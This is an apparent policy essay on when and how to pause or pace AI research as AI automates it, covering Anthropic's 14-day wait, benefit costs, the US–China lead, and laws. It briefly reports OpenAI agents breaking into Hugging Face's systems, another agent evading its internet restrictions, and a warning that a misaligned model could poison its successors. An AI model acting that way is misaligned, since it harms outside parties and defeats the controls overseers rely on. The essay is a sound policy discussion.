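One argument for delay is that safety researchers could get more done during a later pause. People still do much of the work of understanding and controlling AI systems, and they can only guess how more powerful systems will behave. Later, AI systems might do much of this work, and they could study a more powerful model directly. If they made safety researchers four times as productive, a six-month pause then would achieve as much as a two-year pause now. And if the public and the companies will accept only one pause, using it too soon would mean giving up a more productive one later.

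There is some evidence that automated AI research could help with safety. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on a safety problem, though the result did not carry over cleanly to larger models. IFP's plan relies partly on this possibility, since it would move computing power from capabilities to safety once automation becomes dangerous.

A system that can do safety research can probably also do capabilities research, and may be better at it, because pretraining has a single number to improve while many safety questions have no agreed score. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and to monitoring. But he doubts that this progress will be fast enough to allow AI to accelerate pretraining as much as it could. He thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as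 2027.

Relying on AI for safety research also assumes that the AI does the work honestly. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

A late pause would also be harder to enforce. The temptation to break it would be greatest when restrictions on people had stopped working. Governments would need tested ways to monitor AI systems before the pause began, and nobody knows in advance which training run will produce the first system that needs such monitoring.

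Anthropic has begun a small experiment with early restraint. The company now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. It may use the model for alignment, security and safety work immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

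The effect of a wait depends on how quickly one generation of models follows another. The table assumes that work on the next generation stops completely during the wait.

| Time between generations without a wait | Slowdown from 14 days | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10 percent | 33 percent | 43 percent |
| 30 days | 32 percent | 67 percent | 75 percent |

The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. Still, a fixed wait is useful because it slows progress only a little when generations are far apart, and more as they come faster. If each generation really needed the one before it, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however quickly the AI systems worked.

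Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. A two-week rule inside one company is therefore weak evidence that a longer rule would hold across an industry, where some developers would be less willing to comply.

The argument for waiting is convincing about when a pause would be most valuable, but it is not a reason for governments to delay preparing for one. A pause that began after a model capable of AI research had leaked would come too late. It seems most defensible to build the means of enforcement now and to limit the use of AI systems in capabilities research before they can do all of it. A longer pause could follow if safety research needed the time.

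### The cost of delayed benefits

Restraint would delay any benefits of advanced AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and IFP also cites economic growth and new technologies as benefits.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive. For a rough estimate, suppose very generously that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths. Someone who cares only about people now alive, and who counts every death equally, should then accept a one-year pause if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A 30-year halt would have to lower it by more than 20 points.

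Short pauses are therefore easy to justify for anyone who thinks that the risk is at least several percent and that a pause would substantially reduce it. Justifying a halt that lasts decades requires much more pessimism about AI or much more confidence in what the halt would achieve. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept longer delays, because extinction would prevent those people from living.

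Slower AI research doesn't have to mean fewer benefits in the short run. IFP argues that chips taken from automated research could serve customers or run scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

### Losing a national lead

Many Americans fear that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese ones kept theirs, the lead would disappear in 12 to 14 months.

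ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers could not keep up their current pace if American companies slowed down, because part of that pace comes from following the Americans closely. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy similar training material at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. They are also short of chips, and each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only delayed releasing their models, the gap would probably persist, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

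This is reassuring about a modest slowdown before full automation. It would be less reassuring if a Chinese company automated its research first, because a lead of a few months might then grow quickly. A Chinese company could also steal a research-capable model that American companies had chosen not to use.

A country that is ahead can slow down more easily than one that is level with its rival. IFP therefore recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to give the United States more time to manage the risks. Barnett supports similar controls, but to keep the supply chain concentrated enough to inspect. China may see such controls as an attempt to keep it behind, which could make the agreement Barnett wants harder to reach.

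### Pauses that never end, and powers that governments abuse

A temporary pause might become permanent, an objection Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) raised in his 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. The danger is greatest if the pause ends only when someone proves AI safe, because that proof may never be possible.

Some pauses do end: the American government lifted its pause on funding for gain-of-function research after three years. Governments could also write the conditions for ending a pause into the original rule, much as Pachocki proposes to tie each limit to a milestone. But if researchers have no idea how to reach the milestone, the condition amounts to an indefinite ban.

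Governments could also misuse the power to slow research. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a government could slow every company except one it favours. A rule that delayed the release of new models but let developers use them internally would give companies more power too. IFP worries that a widening gap between a company's internal models and public ones could give that company great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. A waiting period for internal research doesn't widen this gap, provided the company complies.

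These are good reasons to give rules expiry dates, let courts review them and treat companies equally. They are stronger objections to the sweeping research bans that might follow a crisis than to the preparations that Barnett and IFP recommend. IFP argues that a government without a plan is more likely to adopt badly designed or even draconian measures when the public demands action.

### What companies have done

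The July letter had more than 1,300 signatories by IFP's count, but it did not itself restrict anything. Anthropic's June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did too, according to Tech Trenches.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measurements of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In it, Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the company's use of coding agents, how its researchers spend their time, and the experiments they run.

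On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay. The company had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The delay is more likely to be real because false statements to investors carry legal risk, but the November announcement was also partly a repeat of what those investors had been told.

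Anthropic hopes competitors will copy its responsible practices. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that competitors may copy that too.

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work after safety incidents. During a security test in July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, the company said it was pausing training of its most capable models and their use with tools. By late November it had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. OpenAI made both pauses in response to containment failures, not because of a limit on how capable a model may become.

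### What governments have done

The American government has mostly relied on companies to police themselves. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits.

That month the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It was to meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would cover human control, ways of testing advanced models and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing Bessent, that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions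 involving AI. IFP would like the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying future limits.

| Measure | What it acts on | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it requests tools | None |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Compute for one training run | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of new AI systems in research | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's pauses | Training and use of its own AI systems | Voluntary |
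| White House accord | Company controls and audits | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | Contact between governments; military use of AI | Political commitment |
| Californian and New York laws | What companies must publish and report | Law |
| Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days | Use of new AI systems at every frontier developer | Proposal to Congress |

With these measures, companies and governments have so far chosen to act on AI systems, computing power and disclosure, not to restrict what human researchers may study. This approach would still make sense after AI research is automated. But the measures that slow anything are voluntary, short and confined to one company.

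The laws deal mainly with risk management and contain little about automated research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally, but IFP finds no disclosure requirement specific to automated research in either. It adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. Chan, Winter and colleagues also conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research or don't specify what companies must report. They cite the two state laws, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an analysis by Kwon and Casper.

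The laws may also miss many models because of how they define the models they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, and many with far fewer.

Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 would protect employees who report dangerous activities. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is the most relevant to automated research. It would require a developer to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.
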